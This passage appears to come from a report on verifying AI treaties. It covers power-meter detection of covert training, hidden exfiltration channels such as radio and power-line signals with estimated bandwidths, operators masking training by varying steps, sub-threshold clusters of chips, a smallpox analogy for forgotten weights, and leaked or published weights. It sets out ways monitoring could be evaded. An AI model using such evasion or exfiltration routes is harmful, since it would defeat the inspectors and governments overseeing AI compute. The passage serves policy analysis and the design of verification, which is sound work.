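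Power meters are easier to install and can help with a different question, whether a data centre is training models when it claims only to be running them. Training repeats the same step, so its power use follows a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern under declared work, although an operator can weaken the signal by varying the steps. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an H200. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter can't by itself confirm that the declared work ran. A permitted model and a banned one of the same size would probably use similar power.

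An operator could also run a banned model and send the answers out by a route that nobody is watching, such as radio signals or faint changes on the power line. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At 1 kilobit a second, a thief would need 250 years to send out the weights, but an operator could send out about 1.8 million words of answers a day as plain text. Inspectors would therefore need other ways to catch hidden work inside the building, such as wiping memory or comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done.

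### What exists in 2026

Nobody has yet built the whole system, and its parts are at different stages:

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proof of erasure | Amodo Design has tested it on small systems and estimated times for larger ones |
| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Cankaya and colleagues have published a design |
| Exact re-running of answers | Cankaya has demonstrated it on a small model |
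| Timed memory checks that tell servers apart | Cankaya knows of no demonstration |
| Complete system for rival states | Cankaya has circulated a working draft |

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but a device that works in a demonstration may still fail against a government with years to study it.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test some of these ideas against attack. The company, which develops verification tools, will install its equipment on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute's team will spend 18 months trying to defeat the equipment, and the partners have promised to publish the failures. The first version relies on security features inside the chips to identify which model is loaded. That may satisfy a regulator,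 but rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chips, so Cankaya's system deliberately avoids relying on such features. Lucid Computing calls its project "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Even a finished verification system would miss small-scale use. Thirteen H100s in a private building would fall below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 and would be very hard to find in a search for undeclared data centres. Whether this gap matters depends on the agreement's purpose. A few hidden copies of a model couldn't do the work of a million people, so an agreement to prevent work on that scale could tolerate them. But one copy might be enough to help someone design a weapon, so an agreement to prevent that could not tolerate even a few.

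### The smallpox precedent

Governments already face a similar problem with smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. Since then only two laboratories have officially held it, one in the United States and one in Russia. Anyone with a single live sample and a suitable laboratory could grow more, so a count of the vials at the two official sites is very weak evidence of how much virus someone else could have.

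In July 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at a government laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. The United States had been one of the two official holders of the virus for three decades and had every reason to want a correct list of its stocks, but its list omitted these vials. Russia's record raises the worse possibility that an official holder might hide stocks deliberately. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, said it had produced smallpox by the tonne while a Soviet laboratory served as the other official store.

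Forgotten copies of model weights are likely for the same reasons. Engineers make backups, change jobs and leave old drives in cupboards. Files are also easier to keep than viruses, since they don't need a freezer and every copy is exact. But a large model needs expensive chips to run, while a virus can spread between people without any equipment. Controls on chips therefore limit what someone can do with a hidden model, and there is no equivalent for smallpox.

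The American government keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, partly because it can't rule out hidden stocks of the virus. Governments could prepare for hidden models similarly, for instance by fixing the software flaws that such models could exploit.

### Weights already published

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Others lose control of them. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online.

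A later agreement could make websites remove such a file, but it could not remove the copies people had already saved. Nobody knows how many of these copies exist, because one download can lead to a thousand copies and many downloaded files are later deleted. Users also retrain published models, which produces new files with different hashes.

Copies of a published model are known to exist outside the developer's facility. Inspectors could still prove that a particular server had no copy, and a list of permitted models could keep the model out of large monitored data centres. Neither measure could stop someone with a dozen or so chips from running the model, or a secret project from training it further. A state that wants to control a model's weights therefore has to decide to do so before anyone publishes them.
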